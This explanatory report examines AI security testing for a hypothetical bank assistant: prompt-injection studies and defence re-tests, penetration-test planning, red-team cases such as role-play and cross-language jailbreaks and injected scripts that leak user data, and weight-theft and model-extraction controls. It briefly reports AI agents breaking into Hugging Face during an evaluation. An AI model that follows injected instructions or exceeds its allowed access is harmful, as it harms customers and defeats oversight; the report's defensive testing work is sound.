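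Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they produced close to 100% on most models. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer, so paying for a better model won't necessarily solve the problem.

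These figures describe an agent facing a selection of attacks that had already worked somewhere, so they don't give the chance that a random malicious e-mail succeeds. The jobs and tools were also simulated, and a real bank would have other controls, such as the £50 cap on refunds.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a later competition with a stricter test of success. The agent had to do something harmful and give the user no hint of it in its final reply. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Concealment matters for the bank because a customer who sees a strange reply may complain, but a hidden refund might go unnoticed until somebody checks the accounts.

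### Twelve defences tested again

Developers can add defences around a model, and many published ones appeared to stop nearly every attack. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve of them. Four of the methods they used to attack language models were following a gradient, rewarding an attacking model for success, evolving better prompts from earlier ones, and asking people to attack the model. In the evolutionary search, one language model generates new wordings, another scores the results, and the next round starts from the most promising attempts.

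The researchers tested most of the defences against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent works with simulated e-mail, calendars and other tools. They selected 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and allowed the search up to 800 queries for each pair. The table shows their results for defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

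| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
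| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

With only 80 combinations, differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the difference between the last two columns is far too large to be due to chance. MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search still beat them in most cases. For every defence in the table, the median number of queries before the search first succeeded was below 50.

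Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the fixed attack never worked, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. An assessor who had only the fixed attack's result might have approved the model.

Training a model to resist known attacks didn't help much either. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, succeeded 2% of the time on the fixed benchmark and 96% of the time under the search. Nasr and colleagues also broke two defences against jailbreaks, with success rates of 98% and 100%.

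In some respects, the attacks were easier than they would be in practice. The search received the filters' confidence scores, for example, whereas a stranger who emails the bank learns only whether a refund arrives. Nasr and colleagues also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks because they considered them less realistic, so the results don't cover the part closest to the bank's assistant. They tested each defence mainly by itself, but PYMNTS reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting as one of several layers, which may work better together. Nasr and colleagues doubt that more filters would solve the problem, since their attacks also got through combinations, but they accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

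A competition with more than 500 participants compared human attackers with an automated search. In the 29 scenarios where the two methods could be compared, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. This suggests that a serious security test in 2025 needed human attackers as well as software.

Human testers may no longer outperform automated attackers. Since the study by Nasr and colleagues, OpenAI has built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and reports that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The two studies used different models and scenarios, and perhaps counted human successes differently. Nasr and colleagues credited the whole crowd with a success if any one participant succeeded, which raises the human success rate. OpenAI's own result needs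 outside confirmation, but an assessor should no longer assume that human testers will find more than an automated attacker.

### Models released in 2026

Some newer models resist prompt injection much better. Besides the results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 given earlier, Schneier on Security quotes figures for several other models on the same benchmark from Gray Swan, all for an attacker with up to 15 attempts:

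| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

These rates are easier to compare than most because the benchmark and the number of attempts are the same. Anthropic reduced the rate by nearly two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A tenfold difference in risk matters to a bank choosing a host. However, the figures come from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the ranking.

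Indirect attacks remain harder to defend against than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate in OpenAI's tests against attacks typed into the chat and a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as in the 2025 competition.

Safeguards around a model can further reduce attackers' success rate, but by how much depends on how persistent the attacker is. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment in 7.03% of single attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 2.09% with them. Earlier in the year, it reported that safeguards for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

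The Decoder notes that Opus 5's clean record in browser scenarios applies to Anthropic's own software. The bank therefore couldn't assume the same protection if it rented the model and connected it to its own refund tool. It would also be sensible to wait for outsiders to test the model, because developers had also reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested.

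### Restricting what the system can do

Nasr and colleagues left "plan-then-execute" defences out of their search because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. With these defences, the system decides which steps to take before it reads any untrusted text. One example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to summarise last week's e-mails about a lost card. The system plans two steps, finding the e-mails and then summarising them. One e-mail contains hidden text asking for a refund. The summary may be wrong, but the system won't issue a refund, because the plan has no step for that and the e-mail can't add one. Unlike a filter, this defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so wording the hidden text more cleverly doesn't help the attacker. Microsoft's FIDES, described earlier, uses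 a similar idea but labels the data instead of fixing the plan.

Five of the fourteen people behind the re-test also worked on CaMeL, which might make a reader suspicious of its exemption. But anyone can check the argument for the exemption, which is that later text can't change the plan if the software fixes the plan first. An assessor should verify that the software does this.

Nasr and colleagues warn that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what a system can do. The bank would have this problem when a customer asks for a refund by e-mail, because the untrusted text is itself the request and the system can't plan until it has read it. The bank could make customers log in and confirm the request, which is safer but less convenient.

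A fixed plan also leaves some attacks possible. If the plan is to read an invoice and pay the account named on it, an attacker can change the account number on the invoice. The bank would need a further rule to prevent this, such as paying only accounts the customer has used before.

Filters can also make an assistant less useful. Two of the filters in the table cut the share of tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, and the search still got past them most of the time. A bank that measured only blocked attacks would miss that its assistant had stopped working for half its customers, so it should report the share of tasks completed alongside the share of attacks blocked.

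### Why success rates are hard to compare

Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four published success rates for prompt injection:

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Computer use with extended thinking | 0% |
| Public competition, per attempt, with the attack hidden from the user | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |

All four can be correct, but a supplier could quote the first and a competitor the last, and a customer who saw only one would be badly misinformed. Descriptions of the same test can also vary. The Decoder presents the 4.7% as a general result for prompt injection, while VentureBeat says it applies to coding environments and also reports the 0% for computer use.

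The number of attempts explains much of the variation, as the last two rows show, but "attempt" can mean several things. In the competition that Zou and colleagues describe, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. Their average success rate is 12.7% because they calculate it per session, and a participant can try several times in one session.

Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with a full description of it. A bank that hides its defences from testers will therefore get results that make it look more secure. It should tell the testers about its defences, because a real attacker may learn about them from a former employee or by trial and error.

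Experiments also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues did not require the attack to be concealed, but He and Zharmagambetov did. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the automated search needed only the attacker's. Scoring can also be wrong. When an automated attacker was scored on how likely it made a model to repeat a certain phrase, it learned to fill its own prompt with copies of the phrase, which raised the score but gave no evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their reported attacks by hand for this reason.

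Results also go out of date when the host replaces the model, or alters its safeguards without renaming it.

Finally, a success rate from a competition depends on who took part and what the prizes rewarded. In one challenge, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 28.8% of the time with no defence and 43.7% with spotlighting, which marks which text is trusted. The prizes are a likelier explanation for the increase than spotlighting making the model so much weaker. The organisers rewarded the shortest successful prompt, so participants who had found one probably kept submitting shorter versions, each of which counted as another success.

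### Measures that a governance test could use now

The experiments suggest measures that IMDA could add today to check 5.9 of AI Verify, which covers release. Each measure is informative only if the company also reports the test conditions.

| Attack | What to measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Share of refused applications that testers can turn into approvals | Permitted changes, number of queries, and whether the attack always works when testers may change anything |
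| Poisoning | Share of planted records that the data checks catch, and whether a model trained on the rest learns the trigger | Number of planted records and how testers disguised them |
| Model extraction | Agreement between the testers' copy and the original on new inputs | Number of queries and the agreement of a trivial copy |
| Membership inference | Share of training records that testers identify at a fixed, low false-positive rate | The attack and the number of reference models |
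| Prompt injection | Share of scenarios with at least one harmful action after 1, 10 and 100 attempts | Testers' knowledge, model version, safeguards, judging rule, and share of ordinary tasks completed |

The poisoning test needs a separate copy of the data and model so that the planted records never reach the live system. It is also the least established of the five tests, because experiments so far have shown how easily a model learns a backdoor but provide much less evidence about how well an ordinary company's checks would stop one.

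A fixed set of prompt injection attacks is still useful as a minimum test, because it takes little effort to run and a system that fails it is clearly not ready. But the result for GPT-5 Mini shows why passing shouldn't be enough for an agent that can spend money. Such an agent also needs an adaptive test by people or software with full knowledge of its defences.

The bank's test need not be enormous, because most of the gains in the search by Nasr and colleagues came within the first 100 to 200 queries. With 30 scenarios and 200 attempts in each, the bank would run its assistant at most 6,000 times, in a test environment with fake money. The bank should count refunds from the payment records.

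The bank could then report something like this: "Testers who knew our filter obtained an improper refund in 1 of 30 scenarios at the first attempt, in 4 within 10 attempts and in 9 within 100. The assistant completed 88 of 100 ordinary requests with the same safeguards switched on." With the date and model version included, a customer would learn far more from this than from a tick under 5.9, and next year's testers could compare their results with it.

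When the host replaces the model, the bank can start by quickly repeating the attacks that worked before. If any still works, the bank has a problem, but even if they all fail, the testers need to search again because the new model may have different weaknesses.

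## What penetration tests and red-team exercises can show

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers attacked a model by itself or an agent in a simulated job. In a penetration test, testers attack the system a company actually runs, including its servers, staff accounts and forgotten storage folders. Security firms have sold such tests for decades, and much of the method carries over to AI systems. But the method relies on a flaw behaving the same way every time, and a language model often responds differently to the same input.

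### One flaw, from discovery to re-test

Suppose the bank hires two testers for two weeks. Before they start, both sides sign an agreement that sets out what the testers may attack, at what hours, and whom to phone if something breaks. The agreement also protects the testers, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. The testers may attack the chat page, the refund tool and the store of policy documents, but not the payment network or the company that hosts the language model.

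The testers begin with reconnaissance. They list the web addresses and software versions the assistant uses, and watch the messages that pass between the chat page and the bank's servers. They notice that every refund request includes an amount.

Next the testers look for flaws. A scanner compares the bank's software with public lists of known weaknesses, which is quick but misses mistakes unique to the bank. So one tester logs in as a customer, changes the amount in a refund request from £20 to £5,000, and sends it. The refund tool accepts it because the bank's programmers enforced the £50 limit only in the chat page. She confirms the flaw by repeating the request with a test account and checking the payment records, since a message reading "accepted" doesn't prove that money moved.

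The testers then rate the flaw. Many firms use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it needs, whether it requires action by someone else, and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, a flaw scores 6.5, or "medium", if any logged-in customer can easily exploit it over the internet and it seriously harms integrity but not confidentiality or availability. The bank may well decide to repair it before some flaws with higher scores.

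The report gives the exact steps for reproducing each flaw, the evidence, the score and a suggested repair. It should also list what the testers didn't have time to try. An engineer moves the limit into the refund tool, and the tester sends the £5,000 request again, along with variants such as £50.01, a negative amount and two simultaneous requests. If the tool refuses them all, the bank can be fairly sure it has closed this route, because ordinary code will keep refusing the same requests.

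### What an ordinary test already covers

Good testers could examine much of the bank's AI without knowing any machine learning. They would check whether one visitor can send 10,000 queries to the eligibility page, and whether the account the assistant uses for refunds can also open the loan scorer's files. In the bank's cloud storage, they would look for chat logs or old copies of the model that anyone on the internet can download. They would also check whether a contractor can alter loan records before the model is retrained on them, and whether the library that opens e-mail attachments has a known flaw.

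*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for public bodies from the UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, covers security alongside many other qualities, such as fairness and accessibility. Its security tests include penetration tests on AI interfaces, checks for data leakage, and checks on who can use the service. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a manager of penetration testers at the security consultancy NVISO, argues that models need a new approach but that traditional testing still works for the software around them, such as login checks and rate limits.

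If the testers can't alter the loan records, the bank learns only that an intruder would find poisoning difficult. The test can't show whether the fraud ring has already poisoned the data by taking out small loans and repaying them, because those records are genuine and arrived in the normal way.

### What has to change for the model

A tester who finds that the refund tool pays £5,000 needs only one more attempt to confirm it. But a malicious e-mail might work one time in ten, so the testers have to send it repeatedly and report a success rate. If the e-mail worked 10% of the time before the repair, the testers need 29 failures in a row in the re-test to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. For an attack that worked 2% of the time, they need 149. NVISO notes that testers can make a model's answers more repeatable by removing the random choice between words, which helps them compare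 versions. They should also test with the settings that customers get.

Testers should aim for harmful outcomes that an attacker could cause. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team first decides what damage an attacker could do, then works backwards to possible routes. Without such a goal, testers can easily collect findings that don't matter much. For example, under the heading of sensitive leakage, Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Banking Chatbots All Exploitable* describes a test in which a chatbot, told that refusing would indicate a malfunction, wrote several paragraphs of invented customer testimonials. These are not leaked customer data, though a phisher might find them useful.

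Suitable goals for a test of the bank's assistant would be "a stranger receives a refund" and "one customer's details reach another person". A model can invent a plausible phone number, so to confirm a real leak, the bank should create fake customers with unique details and check whether exactly those details appear in its output.

The testers also need to try every tool that the model can call, alone and in combination. Looking up an account and sending an e-mail are each harmless alone, but an assistant that does both in that order can send a customer's details to a thief. An assistant with four tools (account look-up, document search, refunds and e-mail) has 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs to check.

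A tester can check the tools without using prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output, so the tester can take the model's place and send the tools any request that a completely hijacked model might send. This is an ordinary penetration test with repeatable results, and it gives the bank an upper limit on the damage that any prompt injection could do through those tools.

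Finally, the bank needs to test more often. Companies often buy a penetration test once a year, but a bank employee can rewrite the assistant's system prompt in an afternoon. The Cross-Government Testing Community recommends a procedure for re-testing whenever the model, data or pipeline changes. Automatically replaying stored attacks is enough after a small edit, but the testers should come back when the host replaces the model or the assistant gains a new tool.

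### A two-week plan for the assistant

Testers should look for ordinary security flaws in the live system, using test accounts, because a clean copy may lack flaws that a real attacker would find, such as a forgotten folder. They should attack the model in a separate copy of the system with fake customers and fake money.

| Working days | What the testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the rules, build the copy and try the emergency stop | Versions of the model, system prompt and tools |
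| 2–4 | Attack the refund tool, staff accounts, document store and software libraries | Steps for reproducing each flaw |
| 5 | Take the model's place and call its tools in every order | Largest possible loss per message and per day |
| 6–8 | Seek a refund or another customer's details through chat, e-mails, attachments and a planted policy page | Every attempt, including failures |
| 9 | Repeat the best attacks 100 times each | Success rate of each attack |
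| 10 | Write the report | Findings, and anything they left untested |
| After repairs | Repeat each ordinary attack, and each attack on the model as often as its earlier success rate requires | Remaining flaws and new success rates |

The attachments deserve attention if the assistant can read images. In one model that Microsoft tested, instructions written on top of an image often worked when the same instructions typed as text did not. Some companies already process refunds from images. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities*, the consultancy's account of its own tests, describes an app that lets customers upload a photograph of a receipt.

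### What testers have found in practice

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In one, the testers used prompt injections in a less common language to find the names of the system's internal functions. They then planted instructions in material the model read, which made it write a script calling those functions. When the system ran the script, it sent out users' private data. Testing only the model could not have shown that its output led to the theft of data.

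In another operation, the flaw was in ordinary software rather than a model. An AI service for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the service request information from Microsoft's internal network. Microsoft updated the library and isolated it from the network.

The review is valuable for such examples, but it doesn't count flaws by type, so readers can't use it to calculate how often products failed. Microsoft was also testing its own products and chose which cases to publish.

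In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). The applications included a virtual assistant at Changi Airport and a tool that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital. The pilot's rules required a technical test of the whole application.

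Only three of the 17 applications were tested for security risks, while 15 were tested for inaccuracy. Testers used red-teaming on seven, but not always to look for security flaws. For example, the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes testing a Malaysian customer-service chatbot by applying ten attack methods to prompts about culture, race, religion and general safety. Feffer and Sinha's *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) warns that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

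Most pairs spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left for testing. They typically used a few hundred test cases, and many needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total. The bank's plan would take its two testers about 150 hours. Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or create suitable test data, and three had trouble repeating their results. At Checkmate, a fact-checking service, the concern was that attackers would make it label scams as genuine. Its testers improved their attacks by using their knowledge of how each step of the system passed work to the next.

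The pilot report also contains a mistake that could mislead buyers. In a guest article, the testing firm Guardrails AI claims that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Testers would need about 92,000 prompts for 99.99% confidence.

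The AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) describes one of the pilot's engagements, a two-week test of a manufacturer's internal chatbot that answered employees' questions about products in English and Chinese. The testers generated more than 1,600 test cases, half in each language, and used 28 attack strategies. The most effective was to ask the chatbot to play a character who ignores the rules. Attacks in Chinese succeeded nearly twice as often as those in English. In one example, the chatbot refused to reveal sales commissions when asked in English but supplied figures when asked in Chinese.

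The case study doesn't give the success rates, so "nearly twice" could mean 2% against 1% or 80% against 40%. The language gap may also be specific to this chatbot, which its owner had adapted from an existing model by adding Chinese vocabulary. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, even though the later stage of training was only in English. The bank should therefore test its assistant in every language its customers use.

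In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent sandbox. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New initiatives announced to help businesses protect data and deploy AI* (2025) reports that the sandbox added AI agents, data leakage and prompt injection, which the pilot had covered only lightly. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Making AI Assurance Work in the Real World*, participants have included the retailer FairPrice Group, which had Vulcan test its public chatbot, and the property company CDL, which had Knovel Engineering test its agents. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* describes a separate sandbox that ran for about four months from August 2025, in which government agencies and Google tried out agents that operate a computer.

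### Whether an ordinary penetration test is enough

One can reasonably argue that the bank should just buy a good conventional test. Attackers prefer easy routes, and a stolen password for the refund tool is more useful to them than a clever e-mail. The FFmpeg flaw supports this view. So does an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from the lengths of the pieces they arrived in. The weakness was in how the service transmitted the replies, so more training for the model would not have removed it.

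But an ordinary test can miss behaviour that a model has learned. NVISO describes a team that tested its chatbot against known jailbreaks before launch. Two days after launch, a user got it to reveal its confidential instructions with a variation the tests had not included. Kroll's testers got past a filter and made a client's chatbot give inaccurate information about drugs. A conventional scanner would have detected neither problem, because the software was working as its programmers intended.

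Reports from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws, support the same conclusion. NVISO cites figures from HackerOne, which runs such programmes, showing that valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in 2025. Some of that growth must reflect the number of new chatbots. The evidence establishes that prompt injection and stolen passwords are both real problems, but a growth rate doesn't show which is more common.

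If the bank could afford only one test of its assistant, it should choose the ordinary one, including the day when a tester takes the model's place. The experiments described earlier suggest that a persistent attacker will probably hijack the assistant eventually, so the bank most needs to know how much a hijacked assistant can do. A £50 limit, for example, offers no protection if a tester can get round it by editing a web request.

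The loan scorer itself approves loans, so an attacker who fools it needs no tool or stolen password. A conventional test could find no problems in any server or account and still miss the fraud ring's backdoor in the model. The bank therefore also needs to run the evasion and poisoning tests on the scorer.

Some of the industry now treats the two kinds of testing as one service. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reports that CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, introduced an accreditation in August 2026 for firms that test AI systems. The accreditation covers prompts, data sources, memory, tools and any systems that the model's outputs affect. Firms must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together.

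### What a clean report leaves open

The bank's testers have ten days, while the fraud ring has a year. A clean report therefore means that these testers found nothing in the time available, and much depends on who they were. The bank can get a rough idea of what a team missed by hiring a second team and not showing it the first team's results. If the first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 9, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is

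12 × 9 / 6 = 18

The two teams found 15 different flaws between them, leaving an estimated three or so undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Accreditation is cheaper for the buyer, and the AI Verify Foundation has approved a first group of testing firms. But an accredited firm can still miss flaws in a particular two weeks of testing.

Outsiders usually can't see that result. Under the rules in IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish their methods, difficulties and effort, but the results stay with the company and its tester. IMDA and the foundation chose not to look at test results during the pilot, and the sandbox offers no certification. Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies would be less willing to take part if they had to publish unfixed flaws. But it means the bank's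 customers can't tell a system that withstood the attacks from one that failed most of them.

The bank's tests also can't fully cover its suppliers. The bank can't authorise anyone to break into the host's servers, so its testers can send prompts to the model but can't check who might copy or alter it. The host's benchmark scores don't show this either, or even that the bank's own system is sound. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out that a model can do well on a public leaderboard and still fail once a company connects it to its own data and tools. The bank could ask the host for a recent penetration-test report and read the scope before the findings.

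Severity scores can mislead too. Suppose an outsider's e-mail can trigger a £50 refund. Under CVSS 3.1, an attack over the internet that needs no login and does limited harm to integrity scores 5.3 if the tester considers it easy and 3.7 if difficult. The formula does not include a success rate. The bank would lose £25,000 if 1,000 e-mails produced 500 refunds and £100 if they produced two, but a tester could give both attacks 5.3. Kroll's *AI Security Testing* reports that 80% of the prompt-injection flaws it found were of high or medium risk, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. Alongside any score, the bank should ask for the success rate, the loss per success and the number of attempts an attacker could make in a day.

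### Keeping the test contained

Tests can disrupt the systems they are meant to assess. During the two-week test of the manufacturer's chatbot, the automated attacks exceeded a limit meant to stop floods of traffic, and the chatbot's interface temporarily shut down. The testers concluded that they should slow their traffic or register their addresses with the client in advance.

In 2026, some tests of AI models reached outside systems because the testers had misconfigured the environment. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The bank's assistant is far less capable of breaking into anything, but it can send e-mail. If the test copy still has the live address book, a test message telling it to write to all its contacts could make it e-mail thousands of real customers.

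The instruction "do not contact outside systems" cannot be relied on to contain the test, because the test is designed to make the model disobey its instructions. The bank should block all outgoing connections from the copy except the one to the model's host, and divert every e-mail to a mailbox that only the testers can read. The copy should have its own passwords, which expire when the test ends. Before the first attack, a tester should try to reach an outside address from the copy and confirm that the connection is blocked. Someone who is not running the attacks should watch the traffic and have the authority to stop the test.

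The sandbox in Singapore provides no testing environment, so there too the company and its tester have to arrange one themselves. They also have to clean up afterwards. If the testers planted a false refund policy among the bank's live documents and forgot to delete it, the assistant could apply it to a real customer months later.

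## What access controls protect, and how to check them

When a tester takes the place of the bank's assistant and calls its tools, the damage she can do depends on what the bank lets the assistant access. Staff and software can also open the weights and training data, and customers can query the model through its interface. Tight control of one of these kinds of access does little to secure the others. Even if only four employees can open the loan scorer's file, a stranger may still be able to copy the model by querying it through the eligibility page.

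### Who can copy the weights

An attacker can bribe, threaten or impersonate anyone who can copy a model. If each of these people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 63% with 1,000 people, 10% with 100 and 2% with 20. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, also treats limiting the number of people with access as a basic control. To resist criminal gangs and dishonest employees, it suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts, some of whom wanted to restrict access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary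 or impractical.

A short list of people who may open the weights file can be misleading, because others may be able to get the weights through a program that reads it. RAND gives the example of a program that returns one weight at a time, which users can run repeatedly until they have them all. Popular tools for debugging and studying models also give full access to the weights. An assessor should therefore ask which programs can read the weights, and who can run or change those programs.

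Two-person approval stops a single dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen password, from copying the model or changing the code that protects it. It fails if the software has an override that skips the second person. It also fails if an attacker controls two employees' laptops and approves his own request overnight. To counter this, RAND suggests a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that protects the model take effect, so that other people have time to object.

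Encryption protects weights in storage, because a thief who takes a backup disk can't read them without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder on that computer can then read them. Confidential computing reduces this risk. The processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that runs only approved code and that the rest of the machine can't read.

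RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing in 2024, although it wasn't yet ready for everyday use with AI chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps in the technology. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on a separate processor, and chip makers don't claim that the protection withstands physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to get data out.

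For training data, permission to change records matters as much as permission to read them. The bank can let loan officers record repayments without letting them alter old labels, and it can require a second person to approve bulk changes. These controls hinder an insider who wants to relabel defaulted loans, but they do not stop the fraud ring, because its repayments are genuine.

### How long a theft takes

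An attacker who gets past all these controls still has to move the file out of the building. If the file has *S* bits and the connection carries *r* bits a second, this takes

*t* = *S* / *r*

A 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy it overnight, in about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, copying it would take about 18.5 days, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

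RAND suggests much lower limits. For an interface where researchers run their own code, its example is data equal to 1% of the weights' size per year. For systems that should withstand state-backed attackers, its example is 5% per year across all connections, enforced with hardware such as a cable that can't carry more.

But a thief may not need to copy the weights in full, because models often still work well when compressed to four bits per weight, and part of a model may be useful without the rest. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that a thief would need to copy at most a tenth of the weights' actual size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that compression could cut the time for a theft from months to days, although they tested it mainly on small models.

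| Outgoing limit | Time for all 2 terabytes | Time for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1% of the weights a year | 100 years | 10 years |

The annual limits suit a research laboratory better than a popular service. A company that sends 30 kilobytes of text a day to each of 10 million customers would use up a 5% annual allowance in eight hours, because its daily output is 300 gigabytes. It could divide the work among about 1,100 sites, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit, but an attacker who controlled all the sites could take the whole model within a week. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether output limits are effective and whether they are practical for companies.

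A limit on outgoing traffic is almost useless for protecting small models. If the bank's loan scorer takes up 50 megabytes, an attacker can copy it out in 40 seconds at 10 megabits a second, and the bank can't set the limit much lower because its website needs the bandwidth. The bank has to rely instead on encryption and on letting few accounts access the model.

A company that can't reduce its traffic can check it for pieces of the model's weights, which an intruder might hide in what look like ordinary replies to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that recomputes how likely the model was to produce each reply and flags the improbable ones. For one model, this slowed theft at least 200-fold. By the paper's estimate, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

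*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a statistical test that an operator can repeat after every reply without the risk of a false alarm building up. The test failed to detect some attacks within 250 replies when they sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes of model weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but leaking the 256-bit key that encrypts them would take only about 8,500, so the method protects a large model much better than its key.

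### Access through the interface

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour without its weights, using the same query access that customers have. If the bank makes visitors log in before they use the eligibility page, it can link each query to an account and block accounts that are misused. This deters casual abuse, but attackers can steal accounts or create false ones.

Limits on each account have the same weakness. If an attacker needs *Q* queries and has *N* accounts that may each send *r* queries a day, the job takes

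*t* = *Q* / (*N* × *r*)

days. Suppose that the bank allows 20 checks a day and that a good copy of the loan scorer takes 10,000. One account needs 500 days, but 1,000 accounts need half a day. The bank could make the limit ten times stricter, and the attacker would still finish in five days.

A limit on the total number of checks doesn't have this weakness, but it lets an attacker shut out genuine applicants. If genuine applicants make 2,000 checks a day and the bank stops the page at 3,000, an attacker can use up the limit every morning and make the page unavailable for the rest of the day.

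RAND recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account, so that an attack spread over many false users can still be detected. This works best when the attacker acts quickly. On a page with 2,000 checks a day, 10,000 extra checks in one day are obvious. Spread over 100 days, they add only 5% to the daily total, which could look like the effect of a successful advertisement. The bank would then have to look for other signs, such as accounts that share a device or applications that differ in only one field.

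The company that hosts the assistant's model can also withhold the probability of each possible next token. Carlini and colleagues relied on this kind of detail to extract the last layer of commercial models. Without it, an attacker has only the text of the replies, which reveals much less per query but is still enough to train an imitation. RAND's suggested interface for systems that should resist criminals still allows the model to return these scores. RAND suggests adding a little noise to the token probabilities only for systems facing state-backed attackers, and it regards such AI-specific defences as less reliable than most of its other measures.

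### What the model itself can reach

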